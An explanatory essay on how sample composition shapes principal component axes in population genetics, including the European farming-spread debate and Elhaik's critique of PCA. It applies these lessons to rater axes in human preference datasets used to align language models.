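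### How much data an axis needs

PCA returns a first component for any data, even pure noise. To see when that component reflects real groups, McVean simulated 80 genomes from one population and 20 from another. With 10 or 100 markers, the first component did not separate the populations, though at 10 markers the genomes formed clusters unrelated to population. With 1,000 markers or more, it separated the two groups, which centred on the positions that the formula predicts.

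Patterson and colleagues had earlier found that this change is abrupt. For two groups of equal size, an axis becomes detectable when

F_ST > 1 / √(people × markers).

A study with 1,000 people and 100,000 markers has an F_ST threshold of 0.0001. Patterson and colleagues put the difference between northern and southern Europeans at about 0.006, so a study of that size would easily detect it. For 100 people and an F_ST of 0.01, the threshold is 100 markers, as in McVean's example. Below the threshold, the first component of a large dataset is essentially unrelated to the real difference between the groups.

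Patterson and colleagues tested the rule on simulated tables of about a million entries, each covering 32 to 256 people. PCA could not detect differences below the predicted threshold, but it usually showed those above it clearly. STRUCTURE, a clustering program that does not use PCA, began to detect differences at about the same threshold. They suspect that no other method would do much better.

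They state the rule only for equal groups, but the same reasoning extends to unequal ones. The variance between groups in the sample has to exceed the threshold, and this variance contains the factor *f*(1 − *f*). Compared with a 50/50 sample, an 80/20 sample needs about 2.4 times as much data (people times markers) to reveal the same two populations. A 95/5 sample needs about 28 times as much, and a 99/1 sample about 640 times. For an F_ST of 0.01, the threshold for McVean's 80 and 20 genomes is about 244 markers, which fits his finding that 100 were too few and 1,000 were enough.

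People and markers are not interchangeable, however. In Patterson and colleagues' simulations, for tables of the same size, those with more people and fewer markers gave stronger evidence of a difference between populations, provided the difference was above the threshold. Bryc and colleagues argue that extra markers cannot make up for too few people. By their formula, a study with 1,000 people and 500,000 markers could discard nine-tenths of its markers and make up the loss by adding 226 people. This result is partly due to their strict test, which counts an axis only if its eigenvalue passes a fixed cutoff, whereas Patterson and colleagues compare the eigenvalue with the noise expected in a table of that size. If the result carries over to rater axes, asking the same few raters more questions would be a poor substitute for recruiting more raters.

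### A map that depends on the sample

McVean modelled nine populations in a three-by-three grid, each exchanging migrants with its neighbours at the same rate. He calculated the expected PCA plot and also simulated it with 180 samples and 10,000 independent markers. When every population contributed the same number of samples, the first two components reproduced the grid. When some contributed more than others, the grid was distorted, even though the migration rates were the same.

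PCA only rotates the data, so it cannot change the total distance between two genomes. But nine populations can differ along as many as eight directions, and the plot shows only two of them. Uneven sampling changes which two directions PCA puts first, which changes how much of each distance the plot shows.

McVean attributes the distortion partly to the subtraction of averages. A population with few samples has a longer average coalescence time with the rest of the sample, because more of its comparisons are with other populations, and the similarity formula includes this average. Even if the similarities stayed fixed, a population with more rows would contribute more of the variance that PCA is designed to capture. The example with raters E and F isolates this second effect, because adding them reversed the order of the components without changing any column mean.

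Sampling can also rotate an axis. Suppose four populations sit at the corners of a square, and their genetic differences match the map exactly. With equal samples, the variance is the same in every direction. If the north-east and south-west corners each supply 40% of the sample and the other two corners 10% each, the first component runs diagonally from south-west to north-east and has four times the variance of the second. A researcher might look for a historical cause of that diagonal, though it comes only from the unequal sample sizes. *Geographic Sampling Scheme as a Determinant of the Major Axis* (DeGiorgio and Rosenberg, 2013) reports a similar effect in a simulated population spreading outwards from one point. The first axis ran either along the direction of spread or across it, depending on which places were sampled.

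Patterson and colleagues knew that the axes depend on relative sample sizes, but wrote that this "does not seem a major impediment to analysis". They mainly wanted to test whether a sample contains any distinct groups, and the exact direction of an axis matters little for that test. It matters a lot for naming the axis or reading distances off the plot.

### Evening out the sample

McVean calls subsampling, or randomly discarding people from the larger groups to make group sizes more equal, "the only way to avoid this problem". His example is *Genes mirror geography within Europe* (Novembre, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), in which the first two components resemble a map of the continent. The researchers kept a random 200 people from the United Kingdom and 125 French-speaking Swiss so that these groups would not swamp the rest. *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population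 genetic studies are highly biased* objects that the groups still ranged from 1 person to 219. Novembre and colleagues also warned that the direction and relative strength of their axes depended on where the samples came from.

"The only way" is too strong, because weighting each person in inverse proportion to the size of their group, as *The peruvian genome project* does, gives every group the same influence on the averages and the variance. In the two-population case, this restores the 50/50 positions without discarding anyone. But each of the 20 people from B then counts four times as much as each of the 80 from A, so a few unusual people in B can pull the axis towards themselves. McVean also allows that someone could devise a method, based on the differences between pairs of genomes, that sample size would not affect.

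Subsampling the larger group can have little effect on PCA's ability to detect a small group, and it can even help. With F_ST again at 0.01, PCA needs about 244 markers to detect the difference between 80 genomes from A and 20 from B. If we discard 60 of the genomes from A, it needs 250. With 950 genomes from A and 50 from B, discarding 900 from A lowers the requirement from about 277 markers to 100, because those genomes were adding more noise than information about how A differs from B. However, subsampling loses detail within A, where finer differences may need all 950 genomes to show up.

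The practice is now common in work on wild animals. For instance, *Whole Genome Sequencing Reveals Substantial Genetic Structure and Evidence of Local Adaptation*, a study of Alaskan red king crab, first ran PCA on all the crabs, then randomly cut every region with more than 16 crabs down to 16 and ran it again.

In *Tracing the introduction of the invasive common myna using population genomics*, Atsawawaranunt, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied the origins of each introduced population of the common myna, an Indian bird that people took to many other countries. They compared results with and without subsampling. Of the 467 birds in their global dataset, 226 came from New Zealand and 77 from India. PCA on the full dataset exaggerated how much the Australian and New Zealand birds differed from all the others. These two groups were well sampled, but they were also inbred. Inbreeding makes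 the birds within a population more alike, so sample size may not have been the only cause.

The researchers then kept 20 randomly chosen birds from each introduced population and repeated the draw ten times, with consistent results. In the subsampled plot, the New Zealand birds clustered with those from Melbourne, Sydney and Fiji, and with a small group from the Indian state of Maharashtra. Using this plot, other genetic evidence and historical records, they concluded that birds from Maharashtra probably founded the Melbourne population, which then supplied New Zealand.

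Before taking 20 birds from each population, however, the researchers had to decide what counted as a population. They used geography and a preliminary round of clustering, which included PCA on the uneven data. For example, they treated the Maharashtra group as separate because its six birds had clustered apart from others collected in the same state. If the uneven sample had hidden such a group in the first round, subsampling by population would not have revealed it.

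## What an axis in genetic data can be taken to show

Geneticists have often interpreted the first principal component as evidence of a historical event. The best-known example is a set of maps that Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues began publishing in 1978. They ran PCA on how common certain variants were in different populations, then shaded a map by each population's position on a component. In Europe, the shading for the first component changed gradually from the south-east to the north-west.

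Farming spread into Europe from the Near East, starting about 10,000 years ago. Either farmers moved in, or the people already there copied them. As François, Currat and colleagues, in *Principal Component Analysis under Population Genetic Models of Range Expansion and Admixture* (2010), recount, Cavalli-Sforza's group took the gradient as evidence that farmers moved in and replaced the hunter-gatherers with little or no interbreeding. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

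1. The first component of the European data runs from south-east to north-west.
2. A gradient like this would not appear unless a particular event had caused it.
3. When a population expands, its descendants differ most along the direction in which it travelled.
4. Another reasonable sample of Europeans would give much the same component.
5. No other plausible history would produce the same result.
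6. Therefore, the gradient records the spread of farmers from the Near East.

The opening premise is a calculation that anyone can repeat. Later work has challenged each of the four premises after it.

### Gradients without migrations

In 2008, Novembre and Stephens showed in *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation* that gradients arise whenever populations resemble their near neighbours more than distant ones, even without a special event. Populations will have this pattern of resemblance if most people have children with someone from nearby.

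Suppose four villages stand at equal distances along a road. Each has a covariance of 4 with itself, 3 with a village one step away, 2 with a village two steps away and 1 with a village three steps away. After we subtract the averages, the components are:

| Component | Village 1 | Village 2 | Village 3 | Village 4 | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.65 | 0.27 | −0.27 | −0.65 | 68% |
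| Second | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 20% |
| Third | 0.27 | −0.65 | 0.65 | −0.27 | 12% |

The first component is a gradient from one end of the road to the other, the second contrasts the two ends with the middle, and the third zigzags. The example contains no invasion, but a researcher who saw the first component might look for one that began in village 1.

The general reason is easiest to see if the populations stand evenly around a lake. Multiplying their covariance matrix by a list of values, one per population, replaces each value with a weighted sum of all of them. The weights depend only on distance, so the neighbours *d* steps to the left and *d* steps to the right count equally. If the values form a wave, the two neighbours add up to a fixed multiple of the value between them:

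cos(*x* + *d*) + cos(*x* − *d*) = 2 cos(*d*) cos(*x*).

The multiplier 2 cos(*d*) is the same all the way round the lake, so the result is the same wave scaled up or down, which makes the wave an eigenvector. In a long wave, near neighbours have similar values and reinforce each other, whereas in a short wave they partly cancel. The longest waves therefore have the largest eigenvalues and come first.

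The ends of the road disturb the pattern slightly, but the eigenvectors are still close to waves when there are many populations. On a two-dimensional grid, the first two components are usually perpendicular gradients, and the next two look like a saddle and a mound. JPEG compresses images using the same two-dimensional waves.

Novembre and Stephens also simulated populations on a grid that exchanged migrants at a constant rate, with no expansion. In ten independent runs, the first component was always a gradient, but its direction varied. In four of the ten, it ran from north-west to south-east, as it does on Cavalli-Sforza's map. Novembre and Stephens found the same shapes in real data from the greenish warbler, a bird whose range forms a ring around the Tibetan Plateau. The first component followed the birds' position along the ring, and the second followed their distance from its midpoint.

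These results mean that a gradient is only weak evidence for any particular migration. They don't rule out a migration of farmers, and because the simulations included no expansions, they don't show what pattern an expansion would produce. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) later combined PCA with a model of how similarity declines with distance, so that researchers could look for other structure after accounting for the waves.

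### A gradient at right angles to the expansion

François and colleagues simulated the expansion of farmers into Europe. They divided the continent into 2,688 cells, with migration rates that depended on the terrain. Hunter-gatherers settled it first. Farmers set out from Anatolia 400 generations ago, and their populations could grow ten times as large as those of the hunter-gatherers. The hunter-gatherers eventually died out through competition. The researchers varied how much the two groups interbred.

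When the farmers replaced the hunter-gatherers completely, the first component ran from south-west to north-east in 19 of 20 runs, at right angles to the farmers' expansion. It did the same in 31 of the 40 runs in which farmers contributed about 80% or 20% of the ancestry. Cavalli-Sforza's south-east to north-west gradient appeared consistently only when farmers contributed less than 10% and the hunter-gatherers had originally spread from the south-west. It appeared in all ten of those runs, at right angles to the hunter-gatherers' earlier expansion. So in this model, the gradient that Cavalli-Sforza's group took as a sign of replacement fits best with almost no replacement. François and colleagues declined to draw that conclusion about the real Europe, partly because sampling can also change the direction of a component.

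One suggested cause is allele surfing. Small groups found each new settlement at the front of an expansion, so a rare variant can become common among the founders by chance, and their descendants then carry it forward. This produces wedges that fan out from the starting point, each with its own common variants. Someone walking in the direction of the expansion mostly stays inside one wedge, whereas someone walking across that direction passes through several. In one simulated dataset, about 1% of the variable sites (108 of 10,581), those where both variants were fairly common, were enough to reproduce the map of the first component.

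This pattern was not an artifact of PCA, because genetic distance, measured directly between pairs of populations, also rose faster across the expansion than along it, and clustering programs produced the same division. Where the two groups had interbred, the share of farmer ancestry declined along the farmers' route. The expansion had therefore left a gradient in the direction Cavalli-Sforza's group expected, but the first component followed a different gradient.

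### One expansion, two samples

Expansions do not always produce a perpendicular first component either. DeGiorgio and Rosenberg simulated a single expansion and sampled it in two ways. The expansion began at the centre of a grid, and settlers founded new populations to the north, south, east and west until the outermost were 40 steps away. Each new population went through a bottleneck of 100 people for five generations, then grew to 500. In the main version, neighbouring populations exchanged no migrants after the founding.

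The first sample covered 861 populations in the north-eastern quarter of the grid. Its first component ran from north-west to south-east, across the average direction of spread. The second sample covered 441 populations in a triangle north of the starting point. Its first component ran north–south, along the direction of spread. The model and its settings were the same for both samples.

DeGiorgio and Rosenberg explain the difference by showing that the first component follows the direction in which the sampled populations differ most. In the north-eastern sample, one far corner lies due north of the starting point and another due east. Separate chains of founders connect them to the centre, so they share ancestors only from before the expansion, and the F_ST between them is 0.629. The F_ST between the starting population and one on the north-eastern edge is only 0.261. In the northern sample,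 the largest F_ST is 0.410, between the starting population and one due north of it at the far edge. The F_ST between the two side corners is 0.220.

Sampling a square instead of a triangle tested whether the shape caused the northern result, and the component still ran north–south. It also ran north–south when unsampled populations could not contribute ancestry to sampled ones. Low and moderate migration between neighbours after the founding did not change either result, but very heavy migration turned the northern sample's component east–west.

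This expansion spreads all over the grid, so one could object that it has no single direction. DeGiorgio and Rosenberg define its "axis" as the average direction from the starting point to the sampled populations, so the axis depends partly on which populations were sampled. But researchers who study Europe are in a similar position, because they see only the part of the farmers' expansion that entered Europe.

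Studies of real Europeans have also found first components that run in different directions. François and colleagues list north-west to south-east, north-north-west to south-south-east, north to south, and east to west. Sampling may not explain all of these differences, since the studies also used different markers.

Even if every sample gave the same component, McVean's result on coalescence times implies that it could come from different histories. If two populations separated 400 generations ago and never met again, the ancestral lines of two people from different populations need an extra 400 generations, on average, to reach a common ancestor. If the populations have instead always exchanged migrants, with one person in 800 moving each way per generation, two ancestral lines in different populations take on average 400 generations to arrive in the same one, because either line can move.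 PCA gives the same expected plot for both histories if the average coalescence times within the populations also match.

### What the components do capture

John Novembre, who co-wrote the paper on waves, also led the study that gives the best evidence in favour of PCA. He and his colleagues analysed 1,387 people at 197,146 markers to make their map-like plot of Europe. After a 16-degree rotation, one direction on the plot accounts for 77% of the variation in latitude and the other for 78% of the variation in longitude.

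They then predicted where each person came from using the two components and a model fitted to everyone else. For populations with more than six people in the sample, the model placed half of the individuals within 310 km of their reported origin and 90% within 700 km. The two components together account for only 0.45% of the genetic variance, so a component can explain very little variance and still be informative.

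Accurate predictions for people left out of the model are much better evidence than a suggestive plot. They show that the components carry information about geography, as the theory of waves predicts when nearby populations are similar. They don't identify the migrations that made those populations similar. Novembre and colleagues thought the direction of their first component might reflect European history, but put more weight on separate evidence, a decline in genetic diversity from south to north.

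Patterson and colleagues were also fairly confident that uneven sampling would have little effect on the eigenvector for a gradient. If researchers sampled only the two ends of a gradient across a continent, the plot would show two separate clusters and no gradient, but the eigenvector should be very similar. This holds for the four villages, where the first component still separates the two ends of the road when the sample includes only villages 1 and 4. The expectation is reasonable when one gradient dominates. But in DeGiorgio and Rosenberg's expansion, populations differ substantially in two directions, and the sampling determined which direction the first component captured.

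Critics had also argued that patchy sampling along smooth genetic gradients makes people from around the world appear to fall into continental clusters. *Clines, Clusters, and the Effect of Study Design* (Rosenberg, Mahajan and colleagues, 2005) tested this with 367,220 runs of STRUCTURE on subsets of 1,048 people and up to 993 markers. With everything else held constant, the evenness of geographic coverage explained on average 4.5% of the variation in how sharply people fell into clusters. Sample size explained 51% and the number of markers 45%. More even samples usually gave slightly sharper clusters, the opposite of what the critics predicted. Genetic distance mostly rose smoothly with geographic distance but jumped slightly across geographic barriers, and Rosenberg and colleagues argue that these jumps produce the clusters.

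This is good evidence that the clusters are not only a sampling artefact. However, it concerns how sharp the clusters are, not the direction or order of the principal components. Sampling also mattered, since people from Oceania formed their own cluster in one set of 100 people but not in another that contained very few of them.

### The four-colour model

Eran Elhaik goes much further than these critics in *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased*. Elhaik argues that researchers can get almost any conclusion they want from PCA, and that between 32,000 and 216,000 genetic studies need re-evaluation.

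The main argument uses a toy model in which each population is a colour, and three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue, take the place of genetic markers. Red is (1, 0, 0), green is (0, 1, 0), blue is (0, 0, 1) and black is (0, 0, 0), so black is 1 unit from each of the other colours. In Elhaik's satirical story, rival research groups each have a favourite theory about the origin of black and keep changing the sample sizes until the plot supports it.

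| Red | Green | Blue | Black | Colour closest to black on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 200 | None (black is in the middle) |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 200 | Blue |
| 10 | 200 | 50 | 200 | Red |
| 25 | 50 | 50 | 200 | Red |
| 300 | 200 | 300 | 300 | Green |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 300 | 2,000 | Blue |

The effects of such choices follow a simple pattern in the table, although Elhaik calls them unpredictable. Whenever red, green and blue have unequal samples, black lands closest to the color with the smallest sample. Black and red differ only in their amount of red. If the sample contains few reds, this amount hardly varies, so PCA puts most of its variation in the third component, which a two-dimensional plot omits. With 10 reds, 200 greens, 50 blues and 200 blacks, the calculated distance from black on the plot is about 0.09 to red and about 1 to green and blue.

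Several of the human examples show the same pattern. PCA usually places Africans, Europeans and East Asians at the corners of a triangle. But when Elhaik used 5 Africans, 25 Europeans, 10 East Asians and 20 Oceanians, East Asians looked like a mixture of the other three. With 10 Europeans and 15 East Asians instead, Europeans fell between Africans and East Asians. In each plot, the group that appears mixed is the non-African group with the fewest people. Elhaik also compared about 320 Indians with varying numbers of Africans, Europeans and East Asians. The Indians appeared European in a plot with only 40 Europeans, East Asian in one with 23 East Asians, and African in one with 25 Africans. Other plots placed Ashkenazi Jews with Amerindians, Finns or people from the Caucasus.

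Elhaik uses the colours to argue that equal samples do not solve the problem. With equal numbers of red, green, blue and black, the plot puts black 0.82 from each of the others instead of the true distance of 1. With 50 each of cyan, purple, yellow and black, rerunning the same code on newly generated individuals moved black next to a different colour.

The second result occurs because those four colours are, unusually, all the same distance apart, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The variance is equal in every direction, so small random differences between individuals determine which direction PCA reports as the first component. An analyst could detect this from the three nearly equal eigenvalues. The result is a good reason not to interpret components with similar eigenvalues, but it has little bearing on data in which one eigenvalue is much larger than the next.

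*Response to Elhaik (PMID 36038559)*, a reply by dshriner posted as annotated code, gives a different explanation for the distance of 0.82. It reworks the colour model and separates two steps that a PCA plot combines. Decorrelation rotates the data onto the eigenvectors so that the components are uncorrelated, and dimension reduction then discards some of the components. After the rotation, black is still exactly 1 from red, green and blue. The distance shrinks to 0.82 only when the plot drops the third component.

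The colour model is also a harder test than it looks, because no method can show the true distances between these four colours in a flat plot. They need three dimensions, whereas geography within Europe needs only two, which is one reason why Novembre and colleagues' plot works so well. This weakens Elhaik's proposal that if PCA fails in such a simple setting, nobody should trust it in a complex one.

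Elhaik's practical warning still matters because real genetic data can have hundreds of components and researchers usually plot two. The evidence suggests that these plots depend on who is in the sample and can make distinct groups overlap, but not that PCA is useless. In African-American data, for example, Patterson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.995 between the first component and each person's European ancestry, as estimated by a program that models mixed ancestry in detail. That study used markers chosen to reveal ancestry, and the researchers already knew which source populations to expect. Elhaik is right that PCA alone could not have supplied this knowledge.

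### Naming a component

An analyst can check a descriptive name for a component, such as "north–south gradient", against the people in the sample. If the analyst instead names the component after a proposed cause, such as "the spread of farming", they need evidence from elsewhere, for example from archaeology, ancient DNA or a simulation of what that cause would produce. The same goes for value axes. If raters at one end of an axis are mostly religious, "religious versus secular raters" may be a fair description. But this doesn't show that religion made them choose differently, because they may also be older or have seen different prompts.

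A statistically significant component can reflect a real but mundane feature of the data that the researchers did not want to study. Patterson and colleagues try to explain every component that passes their significance test. In one medical study, a significant component matched the plates on which the laboratory had processed the DNA. In data from Africa, another had members of a single group, the San, at both ends because the sample included relatives. A batch of raters who used a different interface could produce a rater axis in the same way.

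Waves make second components especially hard to name correctly. Suppose raters lie along a single political spectrum and agree less the further apart they are. If their covariances resemble those of the four villages, the second rater axis will contrast raters at both extremes with those in the middle. An analyst might call it "moderation" and report two dimensions of values when the data contain only one. Plotting the second component against the first helps reveal the mistake, because the points form an arch in which each rater's position on the first component nearly determines their position on the second.

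When two components have similar eigenvalues, the plane they span may be stable even though the separate axes are not, so describing the plane is safer than naming each axis. Naming Luo and colleagues' reward heads calls for similar caution, because even if a head separates funny responses from unfunny ones, its variance may come from some other difference between responses.

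## How the mix of raters changes the axes

Changing the share of each group in a dataset can change the leading rater axis even if nobody's values change. Suppose raters differ in how much they like blunt answers and how much they like jokes, and fall into three groups. Group A is neutral about both, at (0, 0). Group B likes blunt answers, at (2, 0), and group C likes jokes, at (0, 3). For now, everyone within a group has the same tastes.

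If a fraction *b* of the raters comes from B and a fraction *c* from C, the variance is 4*b*(1 − *b*) for bluntness and 9*c*(1 − *c*) for jokes, and the covariance is −6*bc*.

| Shares of A, B and C | Variance, bluntness | Variance, jokes | Covariance | First axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 18%, 2% | 0.59 | 0.18 | −0.02 | Bluntness (3° off) |
| 80%, 2%, 18% | 0.08 | 1.33 | −0.02 | Jokes (1° off) |
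| One third each | 0.89 | 2.00 | −0.67 | A blend, 25° from jokes |

If 18% of the raters come from B, an analyst would report that people differ mainly over bluntness, which accounts for 77% of the variance. If that 18% comes from C instead, the analyst would report that the main difference is over jokes, which account for 94% of the variance.

With equal shares, the first axis has C at one end, B at the other and A in between. No rater trades jokes off against bluntness, but an analyst might conclude that people do and call the axis "jokes versus bluntness". The covariance is negative only because the sample has no group that likes both, and adding an equally large group at (2, 3) would bring it to zero.

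The right mix of raters depends on the purpose. If 80% of the target population belongs to A, 18% to B and 2% to C, then bluntness is the main way its members differ, and equal shares would hide this. Equal shares are suitable when the aim is to give each group the same influence on the axes, whatever its size.

### Variation inside groups

Real raters also differ from others in their own group. The total covariance matrix is the average covariance matrix within groups, weighted by each group's share of the raters, plus the covariance matrix of the group means. If every group has the same covariance matrix, changing the shares alters only the second term.

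Suppose that within every group, tastes for bluntness and for jokes each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. This adds 1 to both variances in every row of the table, which doesn't change the axes but makes them harder to estimate. In the 80/18/2 mix, the variances become 1.59 and 1.18. In a sample of 100 raters, chance alone would then typically rotate the first axis by about 18°, even if the analyst could measure each person's tastes perfectly.

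The mix matters less when variation within groups is large and lies mostly in one direction. If the within-group variance is 0.5 for bluntness and 2 for jokes, jokes come first in all three mixes. Differences between these groups add at most 1 to the variance for bluntness, when half the raters come from B. So if the within-group variance for jokes exceeds that for bluntness by more than 1, no mix of A, B and C can bring the first axis closer to bluntness than to jokes.

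### Raters who never answer the same question

The example assumes that the analyst already knows each rater's tastes. To work them out directly from choices, as Polis does with votes, the analyst needs different people to answer the same questions, and most preference datasets have little of this overlap. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compares three of them:

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
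|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Choices broken down by rater | No | Yes | Yes |

In a table of PRISM with a row for each rater and a column for each comparison, every column has only one filled cell. If we fill the empty cells with the column's average, as Polis does, every cell in a column has the same value, because the average of a single choice is that choice. Subtracting the averages then leaves a table of zeros, so PCA can't find any axes.

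HH-RLHF has the same problem and some others. Its raters made about 1,470 comparisons each on average, which would be plenty for placing an individual on the axes, but the published data don't link choices to raters. With only 115 raters, a group making up 2% of the pool would be two or three people.

Raters overlap more in Community Alignment, but still not much. If each of the 2,582 shared prompts had exactly ten raters, each rater would make about seven choices on them on average. If raters were also assigned at random, only about one pair in fifty would have a prompt in common. Some prompts may have many more raters, which would increase the overlap.

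Processing can also remove overlap that a dataset started with. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, three to five people judged each pair of responses. The developers kept the three ratings that agreed most and averaged them. They discarded the pair if these three differed by more than two points, because they thought the task was probably too subjective or raters had missed something. This makes sense for a dataset meant to measure quality, but it removes much of the disagreement that a rater axis would describe. The developers acknowledge that this filtering partly explains the high agreement in the final data (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect).

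Nearly complete tables of ratings exist for narrower questions. One part of DICES, a dataset about the safety of AI conversations, has 36,050 ratings of 350 conversations by 104 people, about 99% of the total if everyone had rated every conversation. However, the raters judged whether the conversations were safe rather than choosing between responses.

### What shared features can recover

Low-rank models like the one by Barreto and colleagues can be used to compare raters who have no questions in common. Suppose one person picks a blunt answer over a tactful one about a job application, and another picks a tactful answer over a blunt one about a failed recipe. If the model scores bluntness the same way for both pairs, each choice is evidence about that person's weight on bluntness. With enough choices from each person, the analyst can estimate everyone's weights and run PCA on them.

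This depends on the assumption that each person's reward is a weighted sum of shared features, with weights that stay the same across prompts. The assumption fails for someone who likes blunt comments on their code but not on their health. If one group mostly asks about code and another about health, a difference between the groups that comes from their prompts could then appear in the model as a difference in values.

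Different groups of people ask about different things. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) sorted participants' opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion and birthplace predicted them. About 11% of the coefficients were significant at the 99% level, where chance alone would produce about 1%. Older people, for example, asked more about elections and travel than younger people did. Recruiting more older raters would therefore also change the mix of prompts. Many topics still attracted a wide range of people, and some participants wrote nearly identical prompts. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants, for instance, asked whether God exists.

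*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) suggests that a small set of shared reasons covers most preferences, at least for responses on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena). When human raters compared pairs of responses from the site, they chose "other reason(s)" instead of one of the paper's 21 categories of preference only 8.35% of the time. This doesn't show that a person gives each reason the same weight in every conversation.

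In another test of their model, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as stand-ins for people, eight for one dataset and ten for another. They kept only the pairs on which at least three stand-ins disagreed with the majority. They learned features from all but one stand-in, then adapted the model to the one left out using 50 examples. Their model matched or beat the versions without personalised features in most cases. But each stand-in had learned from the pooled choices of many people, so the test is weak evidence of how individuals differ.

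Their bound on a model's error also helps compare the two designs in the table. Its main term is proportional to

√[(variance within raters / *n* + variance between raters) / *m*],

where *m* is the number of raters, *n* is the number of comparisons each makes, and the variances are those of the model's loss. Suppose the variance is 0.09 within raters and 0.01 between them. A dataset the size of PRISM would then have about a third of the error of one the size of HH-RLHF, with less than a sixth as many comparisons. The result assumes that raters are random draws from the population of interest. If 80% of the recruits come from A and only half the population does, adding more recruits from the same source makes the estimate more precise without correcting it.

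Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, replaced numerical features with written descriptions. A language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a short profile of their values, and a second model uses the profile to predict their other ratings. To group people, the method tests 100 of these profiles on every rater, then picks the set of two, four or eight that predicts best when each rater is assigned to the profile that fits them best. No two raters need to have seen the same item. Two groups preserved 60% of the predictive information on DICES and 51% on OpinionQA, a survey of US opinion, and on both datasets eight groups did about as well as individual profiles. Grouping worked less well for hate speech and moral judgements. The method doesn't assume linear weights, but it does assume that a language model can predict how a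 person with a given profile would answer.

### Recruiting different raters

The tests with real raters give some idea of how much the mix of raters matters, though they mostly measure changes in the choice or behaviour of a language model rather than changes in the axes.

PRISM examined how the choice of raters affects people who gave no feedback. It simulated a panel of raters picking one of 21 existing language models for everybody, and did not train new models. It ran the simulation separately for the US and the UK, using samples matched to census data on age, gender and ethnicity.

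Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn at random from a country's whole sample. Others had 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over. Each panel chose the model its members rated highest on average. The researchers then checked how well that model suited the whole sample and people who were not male, not white or under 45, using its average rating and how often people chose it when they saw it.

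Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model with a lower average rating. For the US sample as a whole, panels of 100 men did worse than representative panels of 100 people. Panels of 100 white people appeared to do better than representative panels for the whole sample but worse for people who were not white, possibly because a more uniform panel identifies the majority's favourite more reliably. Even the model that US participants chose most often won only 45% of the time it was shown. It was usually shown with three others, so chance would give 25%.

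The results were similar for the UK, and also when the researchers filled in missing ratings with estimates. But the simulation does not show whether panels chose differently because they had different preferences or because they had talked to the models about different things. The researchers also warn that their samples are too small to be representative on characteristics they did not measure.

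Some of PRISM's regional findings are less certain. Llama-7b ranked seven places lower in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher in Africa. The survey had only 60 participants from Asia and 118 from Africa, and the researchers found that even with 100 randomly chosen people, the top ten models were roughly tied. A sample of 100 people gave only about 14 comparisons for each pair of models, against 168 in the full survey. Shifts of this size could be partly noise.

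Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested the effect of the rater mix more directly than PRISM could. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate one uncensored language model's responses to gender-related prompts. They trained separate models on each group's ratings, using equal numbers from women and men, from liberals and conservatives, and from white and Black participants, and repeated this with seven base models. Because everyone rated items from the same pool, differences in topic were less of a problem than in PRISM.

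| Comparison | Quality measured | Difference | Effect of training on everyone's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's feedback minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 | −0.242 |
| Liberals' feedback minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | +0.083 |
| White participants' feedback minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | +0.083 |

All three differences are statistically significant. As the last column shows, the choice between male and female raters mattered about a seventh as much as training on toxicity ratings at all, while the other two choices mattered more than half as much as training on ratings of emotional awareness. None of the groups had a measurable effect on the quality it was not trained for.

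The direction of these differences is harder to interpret because another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. "More emotionally aware" therefore means that GPT-4o-mini gave a higher score for emotional awareness. Conservative and Black participants had given the original responses higher scores for emotional awareness than liberal and white participants had. A model trained on their feedback might score well with those same participants and still score lower with GPT-4o-mini. The experiment gives good evidence that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence about which group's feedback makes it better.

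A larger study suggests that raters' preferences differ most by age. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 language models. Each person talked to two models at once and said which they preferred. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

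Ranks can exaggerate small differences, and the researchers could not reliably separate many of the lower-ranked models. Each demographic group also supplied only about five to seven comparisons per pair of models, on average. But the groups were similar in size, so noise alone probably doesn't explain why age shifted ranks about twice as much as ethnicity. Participants chose their own topics, which is a more likely complication. If older people asked about different things, as they did in PRISM, some of the age effect may come from the prompts.

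### Demographic groups and individual differences

Recruiters can fairly easily balance a sample of raters by age, gender and ethnicity. Whether this gives representative axes depends partly on how much of the raters' disagreement is between those groups rather than within them.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared how well raters' demographics and individual identities predict their ratings. They used 147,297 ratings of text by 2,614 people, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They trained a language model to predict each rating from the text alone, the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus an anonymous identifier for the rater. Adding demographics improved predictions for raters the model had already seen, but adding the identifier improved them much more. Adding demographics to the identifier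 made no substantial further difference.

For raters the model had not seen, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The earlier improvement came mainly from people with a unique combination of characteristics. If a dataset has only one 70-year-old Hispanic man with a doctorate, his demographics identify him, and the model can learn his habits without learning anything about older people or Hispanic people.

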